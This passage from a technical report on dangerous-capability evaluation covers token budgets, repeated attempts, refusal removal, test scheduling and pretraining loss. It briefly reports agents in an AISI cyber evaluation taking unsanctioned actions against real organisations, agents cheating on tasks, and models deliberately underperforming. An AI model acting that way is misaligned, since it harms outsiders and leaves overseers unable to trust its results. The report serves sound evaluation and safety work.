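| TerminalBench (command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

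These gains overlap, so they can't be added together. Larger budgets helped little on the two software benchmarks, partly because their usual budgets are already large. HealthBench scores hardly changed even at 600 times the usual budget, perhaps because a model giving medical advice has no way to check its answer. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can test its own work, as it can with code and exploits.

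METR also found a small effect on software tasks: the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, barely changed when METR quadrupled its budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), four agent systems kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain per tenfold increase shrank at the largest budgets. The effect of spending may also differ between attack and defence. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on CyBench rose with spending, but agents that spent more did not reliably score higher on a benchmark of defensive investigations.

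### Repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent attempt at a task, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that succeeds on 5 percent of attempts has about a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts, since 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. An evaluator who reports only the 5 percent rate therefore understates what an attacker could achieve with the same model by retrying.

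This holds only if someone can recognise the success. An attacker can see whether an exploit opened the server, but a faulty recipe for growing a virus may look as good as a sound one until someone tries it in a laboratory. On Humanity's Last Exam, where models can't easily check their own answers, McFadyen and colleagues found that extra submissions added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was right and only 9 when it didn't. Failed attempts can also alert the defender. If each failure has a 10 percent chance of getting the attacker shut out, the 64 percent falls to about 33 percent.

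The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every task. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average is still 5 percent per attempt, but over 20 attempts it solves only 44 percent of the tasks. In the extreme case, it always solves 5 percent of the tasks and never solves the others, so repeated attempts don't increase the number it solves.

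One attempt on each of a thousand tasks can't separate these cases, because all of them produce about 50 successes. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that, in general, *n* attempts per task don't determine the success rate over more than *n* attempts, even with an unlimited number of tasks. Researchers still need to forecast that rate, because sampling on an attacker's scale is expensive. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) tests ways to do this with 10,000 samples. A common approach is to assume that success probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The assumption may be reasonable, but it adds information that isn't in the results.

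*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) shows through simulations that putting an observed success rate straight into the formula introduces a further error. If a model succeeds once in 10 attempts, the formula gives a 41 percent chance of at least one success in five attempts. The unbiased method calculates how often five attempts drawn at random from those ten would include the successful one, which is 50 percent of the time. Using the observed rate underestimates the chance of success on average, which is the dangerous direction to err in.

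If a threshold assumes 20 attempts, the evaluator can count 20 attempts at one task as a single run, which succeeds if any attempt does. Using a new task for each run keeps the runs independent, as stopping rules require. The evaluator also measures the rate of success within 20 attempts directly instead of extrapolating.

Whether to use one long attempt or several short ones depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found that, with the total budget held constant, ten attempts began to outperform one at about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but not until 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. Below that point, each of the ten attempts ran out of tokens before it could make useful progress. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

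### Tools, prompts, training and refusals

Better scaffolds have recently made less difference than critics of METR's measurements expected. METR usually tests agents with ReAct, a simple loop of acting and reading the result, or Triframe, in which helper agents propose and rate each action. It compared these with the model developers' own coding tools. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7 percent of resamples of the results. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5 percent. Neither difference was statistically significant.

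METR cautions that its versions of the commercial tools were rough, and that the tools' designers expected a human to check in on the work. Preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better with the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 with Triframe. Trying two quite different scaffolds on a new model is therefore probably more useful than perfecting one.

Published measurements of the gains from prompt search and fine-tuning are scarcer and mostly old. METR (2024) ran agents built on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 through a mixed set of tasks. According to PulseAugur's summary, OpenAI's further training of its model raised the success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while METR's changes to prompts and tools produced smaller gains that were not statistically significant. This was evidence that a competent developer had already captured most of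 the gains available from modest effort, but we can infer little from it about what a specialist could achieve by fine-tuning a current model on exploit writing.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* compares such different improvements by converting each into a "compute-equivalent gain", the increase in training compute that would improve performance by the same amount.

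Removing refusals matters because a refusal counts as a failure. Suppose a model one step above the cut point would succeed on 73 percent of tasks there but refuses 30 percent of them. Its success rate falls to 51 percent, so it appears to be almost at the cut point. Repeating the refused tasks may not help, since a model that refuses a request will often refuse it again. The evaluator needs a version of the model without refusal training, or at least without the filters around it.

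OpenAI's framework covers most of these forms of effort. According to the passages Stelling and colleagues quote, its evaluations should use the highest system settings, a model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds. They should also include fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), which would let others train the model further. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

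### Adding effort to the response curve

A simple way to combine ability and effort is to assume that each doubling of effort raises effective ability by a fixed amount, *g*. If θ₀ is the model's ability at a starting effort *e*₀, then

θ(*e*) = θ₀ + *g* log₂(*e*/*e*₀),

and the chance of success on a task of difficulty *d* becomes

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ₀ + *g* log₂(*e*/*e*₀) − *d*))).

This is an illustrative model, not an established law. Suppose *g* is 0.5, so each doubling of effort adds 0.5 to ability, and an AI model's level is the 4-hour task, which is an ability of 2. The 16-hour cut point is at 4, so the model needs four doublings, or 16 times the effort, to reach it.

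If we plot difficulty against effort, measured in doublings, the tasks that a model solves half the time lie along a sloping line instead of at a single point. The model has crossed the threshold if that line is at or above the cut point *c* at the attacker's effort level, *e*\*.

AISI's figures allow a rough check on *g*. Going from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million is 4.3 doublings. The recent model whose horizon rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours gained 2.6 steps, so *g* is about 0.6 steps per doubling. The rise from 2 hours to 14 hours implies 0.65. By contrast, METR's test of Opus 4.5 on software tasks implies a value near zero. Repeated attempts give values similar to those from AISI's figures. With a discrimination of 1, raising the success rate from 5 percent to 64 percent over 20 independent attempts is equivalent to 0.8 steps per doubling, and the case in which half of the tasks are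 impossible gives 0.6.

The effort required is very sensitive to *g*. Closing a gap of two steps takes about 8 times the effort if *g* is 0.65, 16 times if it is 0.5, and 256 times if it is 0.25. AISI also found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. Over the past year, the horizons of the leading models grew about 60 percent faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Using a value of *g* from last year's models would therefore tend to make a new model look safer than it is.

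### Matching the attacker's budget

The evaluator has to choose *e*\* based on assumptions about the attacker, and different assumptions can give different verdicts on the same model. A state agency could spend millions on one target, while an amateur might stop at a monthly subscription. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high-spending end of the curve is informative about well-resourced attackers and the low-spending end about how many people could do harm.

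An attacker has to succeed against only one target, but an evaluator needs results from many tasks. Suppose a criminal group can spend $10,000 on an attack and each run costs $10, as AISI's did on average. The group can afford 1,000 runs. If each run independently has a one in a thousand chance of success, the group has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Matching that effort on 20 tasks would cost the evaluator $200,000.

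Irregular has proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. At $10 per run and a 5 percent success rate, it is $200. If the token limit is very low, few runs succeed, so the cost per success is high. If the limit is very high, the evaluator pays to prolong runs that went wrong long ago. AISI suggests looking for the limit in between that minimizes the cost per success.

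That limit is a good guide to what a thrifty attacker with many possible targets would do. It is too low for an attacker who would spend almost anything to reach one particular target, because models solve some tasks only late in a long run. Falling token prices also raise *e*\* even if the model doesn't change. With *g* at 0.5, the same attacker gains a full step each time token prices fall by three-quarters.

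### Searching difficulty and effort together

The level-set algorithm of Gotovos and colleagues could map the whole plane of difficulty and effort, but to judge whether a model crosses the threshold, evaluators only need to know how it performs on tasks at the cut point under the attacker's effort. Runs with less effort are useful to the extent that they help predict that performance.

Suppose the evaluator starts at 2.5 million tokens per run and thinks the attacker would use 160 million, which is six doublings. Experience with other models suggests *g* is between 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows the predicted ability of three models at the attacker's budget, with the cut point at 4.

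| Ability at 2.5 million tokens | At 160 million, *g* = 0.3 | *g* = 0.5 | *g* = 0.7 | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.8 | 8.0 | 9.2 | Conclude "crossed" |
| 1 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5.2 | Raise the budget |
| −2 | −0.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 | Conclude "below", after a few checks |

The model with an ability of 5 has already crossed the threshold at the cheap setting. No plausible value of *g* would change the conclusion for the weakest model, though a few expensive runs are still worthwhile in case it benefits unusually strongly from more tokens. Only the middle model needs a full search at higher budgets. This can save a lot of money, since at $1.20 per million tokens, sixteen failed runs cost about $50 at the lowest budget and about $3,000 at the highest.

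If the evaluator saves the state of each unfinished run, it can later extend that run from 2.5 million tokens to 10 million, then to 40 million, and pay only for the extra tokens. One long run also gives the result at every lower limit, because the evaluator can count it as a failure at any limit below the point where it succeeded. METR and AISI both draw their curves this way. The reconstruction is imperfect when an agent knows its budget because, as METR notes, an agent running out of tokens may "panic" and submit whatever it has.

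To measure *g*, the evaluator needs tasks that the model sometimes solves at each budget. At the low setting, the model may fail every task at the cut point, so the evaluator can't estimate the slope from those tasks. The evaluator can use easier tasks instead, as long as they then check the prediction with some runs at the cut point. AISI found that newer models benefit most on harder tasks, which suggests that a slope estimated from easy tasks could be too shallow.

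The forecast is more precise when the measured range is wider. Suppose the evaluator runs 16 separate tasks at each of two budgets, which gives a standard error of half a step at each. If the budgets are 2.5 million and 40 million tokens, the forecast for 160 million has a standard error of 0.8 steps. If the larger budget is only 10 million, the standard error is 1.8 steps, and the 95 percent interval is about as long as the whole seven-task scale. The evaluator should extrapolate over a shorter range than it has measured.

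### When returns flatten

The evaluator can stop raising the budget once more effort no longer helps, but it is hard to tell when that has happened. McFadyen and colleagues compare the success rate at the full budget with the rate at half the budget, and call the remaining growth weak if it is less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models they examined on AISI's cyberattack tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

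A single success can change whether growth counts as flat. The cyberattack suite has 71 tasks with five runs each, or 355 runs. One additional success between 25 million and 50 million tokens corresponds to growth of 0.9 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, which counts as flat, but two correspond to 1.9, which doesn't. For a threshold search, a better rule is to stop when even the steepest slope consistent with the results would leave the model below the cut point at *e*\*.

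AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing. This check is more useful than tracking the average score, which can rise just because the model becomes more reliable on tasks it could already do.

Published results show that extrapolation can overestimate or underestimate a model's capabilities. AISI reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25 percent. If performance on SWE-Bench Pro had kept improving at that rate, going from 16 million to 30 million tokens would have added several percentage points, but McFadyen and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.3 points. Straight-line extrapolation would have overestimated the models' capabilities, which would mean a false alarm when testing for a danger threshold.

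The opposite error, clearing a model that would succeed on a larger budget, is more serious. An evaluator who tested The Last Ones at 5, 10 and 20 million tokens and counted only completed attacks would have recorded zero each time. Extrapolating from those results would have cleared models that succeeded on larger budgets. A run of zeros doesn't show that returns have flattened, because the model has not yet started to succeed. Counting partial progress helps, and AISI does this by recording how many of the network's 32 steps each model completes.

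A flat curve can also be an artefact of the test. McFadyen and colleagues used only one simple scaffold and stopped a run when the model repeated itself, so they present their results as a lower bound. With a better memory system, the model might have achieved more with the same number of tokens. A slope measured in tokens doesn't predict the effect of fine-tuning or a new tool. A model that deliberately underperforms could also produce a flat curve at any level.

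The evaluator can test an extrapolation before relying on it by fitting the line without the results from the largest budget tested, then comparing the line's prediction with those results. If the prediction misses by more than the margin of error, the evaluator should widen the forecast's uncertainty range or test at a budget closer to the attacker's. A successful check at 40 million tokens is good evidence about performance at 80 million but weak evidence about performance at a billion.

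### When stronger elicitation makes the test hazardous

Drawing out a model's full ability means removing obstacles, some of which also protect the outside world. An agent with open internet access, no filters and a large budget is closer to what an attacker would use, but it can also do more damage.

Early drug trials involve a similar problem, because doctors want to know how patients respond to a high dose but can't safely begin with one. In the continual reassessment method, which John O'Quigley and colleagues proposed in 1990, researchers choose a target risk, such as a 25 percent chance of a serious side effect. They start with a rough curve for how the risk rises with the dose and update it after each patient or small group. The next patients get the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target. An adaptive test uses the same loop, with tasks in place of doses. In later versions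 of the method, researchers start at the lowest dose, never skip an untried dose on the way up, and stop if even the lowest dose appears too harmful.

An incident at AISI in the summer of 2026 shows why the precautions matter. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyberattack evaluation in which the institute gave agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting harm.

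These settings had been common practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgment as capabilities advanced. Successive AI models differ more than a drug trial assumes successive patients do, so permissions that were safe for one model may be unsafe for the next. The natural rule is to start each new model at the lowest step, with few tokens and no outside access, and to add one permission at a time after reviewing what the agent did.

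A few runs without problems at each step are not enough to show that the step is safe. If 8 percent of runs go wrong, as in AISI's evaluation, ten independent runs have a 43 percent chance of showing no problem. Agents may also affect each other's behaviour, which patients in a trial seldom do, and the people at risk are outsiders who, unlike those patients, never agreed to take part. The evaluator therefore needs effective containment even when early runs look harmless.

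AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for resuming them. On 1 October it reported that it had met them and could resume most of its testing that week (AISI (2026), in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*). It had tightened control of internet access, which staff must now justify rather than grant by default, and introduced monitoring that can flag or block an agent's actions during a run. It had also reconsidered the design of its tests, partly because some agents in the summer evaluation had received faulty instructions implying that no permitted solution existed. By early December AISI was again publishing results from its most difficult tests, including two OpenAI models' success on its hardest simulated network (Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*).

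Tighter controls can lower the measured ability, because a real attacker has the whole internet. An evaluator can restore some realism with local copies of the tools and websites an agent is likely to need, and can estimate the remaining gap on harmless tasks. An evaluator can often show that a model has crossed the threshold without using the riskiest settings, but may need them to clear a strong model. If the evaluator can't yet run the test safely at the attacker's level of effort, it should report the model as not cleared and keep the stronger safeguards in place until it can.

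## Where to put tests, and when to run them, as models improve

The danger threshold stays fixed, but each new model may be closer to it than the last. Good tasks take a long time to build, so evaluators have to choose their difficulty levels well in advance. They also have to decide how long to rely on the latest result before testing again.

### How a test suite misses a crossing

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models a test suite that tracks danger over time, with danger levels, *y*, on a single axis. The test sensitivity, *r*(*y*), is the rate at which the suite detects danger at level *y* in an AI system that has reached that level. The evaluator's estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level that any test detects. Because tests can miss danger, the estimate is usually below the system's true level, *y*ₜ.

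To find the chance of a given shortfall, divide the range between *ŷ* and *y*ₜ into thin slices. The tests in a slice of width *du* detect something with probability *r*(*u*)*du*, and find nothing with probability 1 − *r*(*u*)*du*. Multiplying the second probability over all the slices gives the chance that the suite detects nothing above *ŷ*:

*F*(*ŷ*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) *du*), with the integral running from *ŷ* to *y*ₜ.

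Replacing *ŷ* with the threshold gives the chance of missing a crossing. Only tests between the threshold and the true level affect this chance.

Sensitivity translates roughly into a number of tasks. If each of *n* independent tasks at one level reveals the danger with probability *p*, they all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the sensitivity over that level is −*n* ln(1 − *p*). A sensitivity of 2 takes about three tasks that each have an even chance of revealing the danger. A single task with a 10 percent chance gives a sensitivity of about 0.1.

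In the main example, the threshold is at 5 and the maximum is 10. The evaluators test well up to level 6 but have no resources to build harder tests, so the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above that. If it is 0.5 below level 6, the integral from 5 to 10 is 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss is exp(−0.9), or 41 percent. If it is 2 below level 6, the integral is 2.4 and the chance is 9 percent. Those are the chances of a miss by the time danger reaches its maximum. The formula also gives them for earlier points:

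| True level of danger | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 0.5 below level 6 | Chance of a miss, sensitivity 2 below level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 78% | 37% |
| 6 | 61% | 14% |
| 8 | 50% | 11% |
| 10 | 41% | 9% |

Most of the protection comes from tests at the level just past the threshold. If the suite misses the crossing there, it will probably keep missing it for a long time.

Bova and colleagues also calculated the average delay before detection, assuming that danger rises by one level per period. The delay is just under 0.5 periods with the more sensitive suite and 1.27 with the other. This average covers only the crossings that the suite detects, so it can fall even as the suite misses more of them. A suite with a sensitivity of 0.5 at every level up to 10 has a longer average delay, about 1.5 periods, but only an 8 percent chance of a miss.

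### Dividing tests between the frontier and the threshold

Bova and colleagues found that building only very hard tests increased the average delay by about one period. They swapped the two sensitivities, so that the suite tests thoroughly above level 6 and hardly at all below it. By the formula, there is still a 90 percent chance that the suite has missed the crossing when a system reaches level 6. The suite also gives little warning as a system approaches the threshold of 5, since the highest detected level averages only about 1 for a system exactly at the threshold.

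Bova and colleagues then considered how to build a test suite over time with limited resources. If evaluators test only near the current frontier, their estimates fall further behind each round, because they aim each round of tests using the previous round's low estimate. If they test only at the threshold, they can't see the trend towards it. They may then take the lack of warnings as a sign that the threshold is far away, and invest less. Bova and colleagues therefore advise dividing each period's budget between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe danger.

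The exponential in the formula gives diminishing returns, which helps to explain this advice. Suppose an evaluator has 3 units of sensitivity in total, the next few models will probably be between levels 2 and 4, and the threshold is at 5.

| Where the sensitivity goes | Chance of detecting danger above level 2 by the time it reaches 4 | Chance of detecting the crossing by the time danger reaches 6 |
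|---|---|---|
| All between levels 2 and 4 | 95% | 0% |
| All between levels 5 and 6 | 0% | 95% |
| Half in each range | 78% | 78% |

In either range, the first half of the budget gives a 78 percent chance of detection, and the second half adds only 17 percentage points. But as models approach the threshold, tests just beyond it should get more of the budget than an even split would give them.

An evaluator who waits to build the harder tests has to do the same work in less time, and knows less about how fast danger is rising and therefore where to aim them. Bova and colleagues also describe a test suite that loses funding as commercial competition grows. Its early tests keep the danger estimate accurate for a while, but just past the threshold the estimate falls far behind the actual danger. A suite's good record at low danger levels is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate at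 higher ones.

The model is better for comparing strategies than for calculating a real test suite's chance of a miss, because nobody seems to have measured *r*(*y*) for a real suite. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another independent evaluator, and found it hard to infer sensitivities from the reported results. Their model also puts all danger on one axis, so it would not show that an AI system is unusually good at one route to harm.

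### When a false positive sets the estimate

The formula assumes that a system always fails tests of danger above its true level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. Bova and colleagues made this assumption to simplify the mathematics and suggest relaxing it in later work.

Treating a pass as proof of capability is reasonable for some tasks. An agent that breaks into a server, for example, has shown that it can break into that server. It is less reasonable for multiple-choice questions, which a model can guess, or for tasks that have leaked into training data. Agents also cheat, and according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning found many cases of this.

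Reporting the highest detected level makes the estimate very sensitive to false successes, because one is enough to set it. If a suite has 20 tests above a system's true level, and each has a 2 percent chance of a false success, the chance of at least one is 33 percent. In the version of the model that Bova and colleagues use for testing over time, the estimate can never fall, so the effects of false successes would accumulate. After four rounds with fresh tests, the chance of at least one would be 80 percent.

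Requiring a second success on a new task cuts the chance of a false alarm in one round from 33 percent to below 1 percent. But it also makes real dangers easier to miss, because a capability that shows up in half of all runs would pass both tests only a quarter of the time. It is better to treat the first success as a reason to run more tests at that level, and then decide using a stopping rule.

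People may be too quick to dismiss a real warning as a false positive when a release date is close. Bova and colleagues list such motivated reasoning among the barriers to good testing. They recommend that evaluators preregister new tests near the threshold, along with the results they would expect if current danger estimates are accurate and if they are biased. An evaluator could also write down beforehand what evidence would justify discarding a success.

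### Forecasting the next model's ability

Evaluators need to forecast how capable the next model will be in order to decide where to put the next round of tests. The forecast can serve as the prior in an adaptive test.

The simplest forecast extends the trend in past models' abilities, but the trend can change. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast over two years as in the two years before, and Epoch AI dates this 90 percent acceleration to April 2024. Someone who extended the old trend at that point would have expected the next 13 months or so of progress to take two years. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several candidate curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. A forecaster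 can use the same test to weight several curves instead of relying on one.

Developers can also test smaller models, or early checkpoints of the new model, and extrapolate, but extrapolating is difficult. Anthropic disclosed in its October 2024 review that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer" mentioned in its first policy. Its techniques could not predict such a buffer confidently, so the company relied on observation and rough estimates.

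The next model may also be trained with more compute than any earlier one. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated what models can achieve with a given amount of pretraining compute. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results and more than 2,000 new ones, on six general benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models with a given amount of compute should score below. They call this curve a capability boundary. It is more useful than an average for forecasting danger, because evaluators want to know what a model could do after good further training.

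Zhang and colleagues fitted the curves to older models and checked them on newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. In mathematics the boundary kept rising, so newer models beat it more often than intended. Models with only pretraining were already close to the boundary on a knowledge benchmark but far below it in mathematics. An early checkpoint could therefore be a fair guide to the final model's knowledge but a poor one to its reasoning.

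Testing thousands of models is expensive, so Zhang and colleagues also developed a method for choosing which ones to test. It is based on I-optimal design, which picks the measurements that make a fitted curve's predictions as precise as possible on average. The method recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20 percent of the full evaluation budget, and with as little as 5 percent on some benchmarks. Testing a larger model uses more of this budget.

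That saving comes from choosing which models to test, and an adaptive test saves by choosing which tasks to run, so a developer with dozens of checkpoints and fine-tuned versions could use both. But the study concerned general benchmarks, not danger thresholds, and its checks on newer models covered only amounts of compute that the older models had also used. It is therefore weak evidence about a model larger than any before it, which is often the one an evaluator most needs to forecast.

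### Pretraining loss as a warning

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A lower loss means the model gave more probability to the words that came next. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, so it gives an early indication of how capable the finished model will be.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's model losses in November and argued for using loss to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Under this proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

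In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used data on 13 models since GPT-3.5 to calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The measurements used a small set of data from OpenAI's own code, and some commentators suspect that they exaggerate the change.

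Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December with the company's own loss curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the article, lists them:

- loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants;
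- developers can shift the figure by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation;
- a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

The first drawback matters most for forecasting. The summary gives these losses for four OpenAI models, along with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
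|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but their scores were 22 points apart. GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss but scored 12 points below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

A warning system based only on loss would not have triggered for years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and the shift to reasoning models.

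Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured how much models improve without a drop in loss. Among reasoning models with published weights, capability scores at a fixed loss rose about half as fast (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent) as the best scores overall. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models. If it does, a developer whose loss stayed flat would still approach a danger threshold at about half the usual speed.

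Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could game a limit. In their example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They also worry that developers would keep finding better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still support the limit as one part of a wider system.

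These objections are weaker if a low loss triggers testing instead of a halt. A developer then gains less from disguising its loss, and an unnecessary trigger leads only to an extra round of tests. A sharp fall in loss is a good reason to test early, though a flat loss doesn't justify delaying tests. Companies also don't need to compare their figures with each other, because each can watch for changes in its own. Kaplan proposes tracking several other measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

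### When to test again

A fixed interval is the simplest schedule, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to it. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval. The company finished one round three days late because it was improving its elicitation. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The 2026 rewrite of the policy commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI. A revision in May 2026 refined how the company updates its assessment of individual models between reports.

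A fixed testing interval does not account for how close the models are to the threshold or how fast they are improving. Suppose the latest test put a developer's best model at an ability of 2, with a standard error of 0.5 steps, and the cut point is 4. Abilities have been rising by 0.25 steps a month, with a standard error of 0.08. The table shows the forecast probability that the best model has crossed the cut point, both at that rate and if the rate and its standard error are twice as large.

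| Months since the last test | Usual pace | Double pace |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | under 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 50% |
| 6 | 24% | 82% |

If the evaluator keeps to the 5 percent alarm level discussed earlier under safety margins, a new test has to finish within about four months at the usual pace of improvement, or about two months at double the pace. A test that takes six weeks has to start six weeks before that deadline. A six-month schedule would be far too late at either pace. METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before suggests that testing intervals chosen a few years ago need shortening.

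Tests also have to be closer together as models approach the cut point. At the usual pace, if the latest test put the model at 3 instead of 2, the forecast reaches 5 percent in about three weeks. With four times as many runs per test, the standard error falls to a quarter of a step and the next test can wait two months. That takes about a third more runs per month but only a third as many rounds, which is worthwhile if each round needs a lot of preparation.

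A second option is to test whenever compute has grown by a set factor. This adapts to the pace of training, but the timing of tests then depends on what counts as compute. Anthropic's current policy illustrates ordinary progress with a threefold yearly increase in compute and a threefold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency, which together make a ninefold increase in "effective" compute. Doubled progress, meaning two years' worth in one, would be an 81-fold increase.

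Suppose a company tests after every sixfold increase in compute. If it counts effective compute, it tests about every ten months at the ordinary pace of progress and every five months if that pace doubles. If it counts only raw compute, it tests every 20 months, even if better algorithms double the pace of progress. Counting effective compute avoids this problem, but the company then has to estimate how much its algorithms have improved, which outsiders can't easily check.

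The third option is to test when the forecast probability of a crossing passes a set level, as in the example. This concentrates testing where it is most useful, but it depends on the forecast. Bova and colleagues warn that evaluators who rely too heavily on past trends may recognise a sudden change much too late. A developer could also delay a test by choosing a forecast that makes a crossing look unlikely.

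The schedules work best together. A company could test whenever the forecast probability reaches a published level, and no later than a maximum interval or a set increase in effective compute since the last test. It should also test after any change that past data can't account for, such as a new method of reinforcement learning. To keep up with fast progress without rushing elicitation, it could run a small test often and save the full evaluation for models that the small test can't rule out as dangerous.

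The forecast should influence the schedule more than it influences the verdict, because it is based on evidence from older models. An evaluator can use it to choose the test date and the first tasks, then reach the verdict with Wald's test or a wide prior.

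## When models outgrow the hardest tasks

An adaptive test can choose only from the tasks in its bank. Once a model solves even the hardest of them almost every time, no selection rule can find an informative task, and the evaluator has to build harder ones. This happened to METR's time horizon suite in spring 2026 and to the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network that autumn.

### Above the hardest task

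The hardest of the seven example tasks takes a skilled person 64 hours and has a difficulty of 6. With a discrimination of 1, the logistic formula gives these values for models at or above that level:

| Model's ability | Chance of success on a 64-hour task | Information from one run | Runs for a standard error of half a step | Chance that 20 runs all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 0.25 | 16 | under 1% |
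| 7 | 73% | 0.20 | 20 | under 1% |
| 8 | 88% | 0.10 | 38 | 8% |
| 9 | 95% | 0.05 | 89 | 38% |
| 10 | 98% | 0.02 | 226 | 70% |
| 11 | 99% | 0.007 | 602 | 87% |

When a model's ability θ is well above the difficulty *d* of the hardest task, its chance of failing that task is close to exp(−(θ − *d*)), so each additional unit of ability divides the information the task provides by about 2.7.

If all 20 runs succeed, the results give a lower bound on the model's ability but no upper bound. At 95 percent confidence, the true success rate is at least 86 percent, which implies an ability of at least 7.8. Sixty straight successes would raise the lower bound on ability to 9.0.

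Whether this matters for a danger threshold depends on where the cut point is. If it is at 4, a perfect score on the 64-hour tasks is enough to show that the model has crossed it, and how far above 4 the model is matters only for ranking models. The lack of harder tasks becomes a problem when the cut point is near or above the top of the bank. If the cut point is 8, the level of a 256-hour task, the bank can still show that a weak model is below it, because a model at the cut point would fail two 64-hour tasks in a row only 1.4 percent of the time. But showing that a model has crossed takes 24 straight successes, and even then the conclusion depends on the assumed discrimination. If the true discrimination is 2 instead of 1, the same 24 successes show only that the ability is at least 7.

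METR says it does not publish a 99 percent time horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An evaluator who infers high ability from a near-perfect score has the same problem. If the danger threshold is above the hardest task in the task bank, it is safer not to clear a model that solves every task.

### METR's ceiling and its November update

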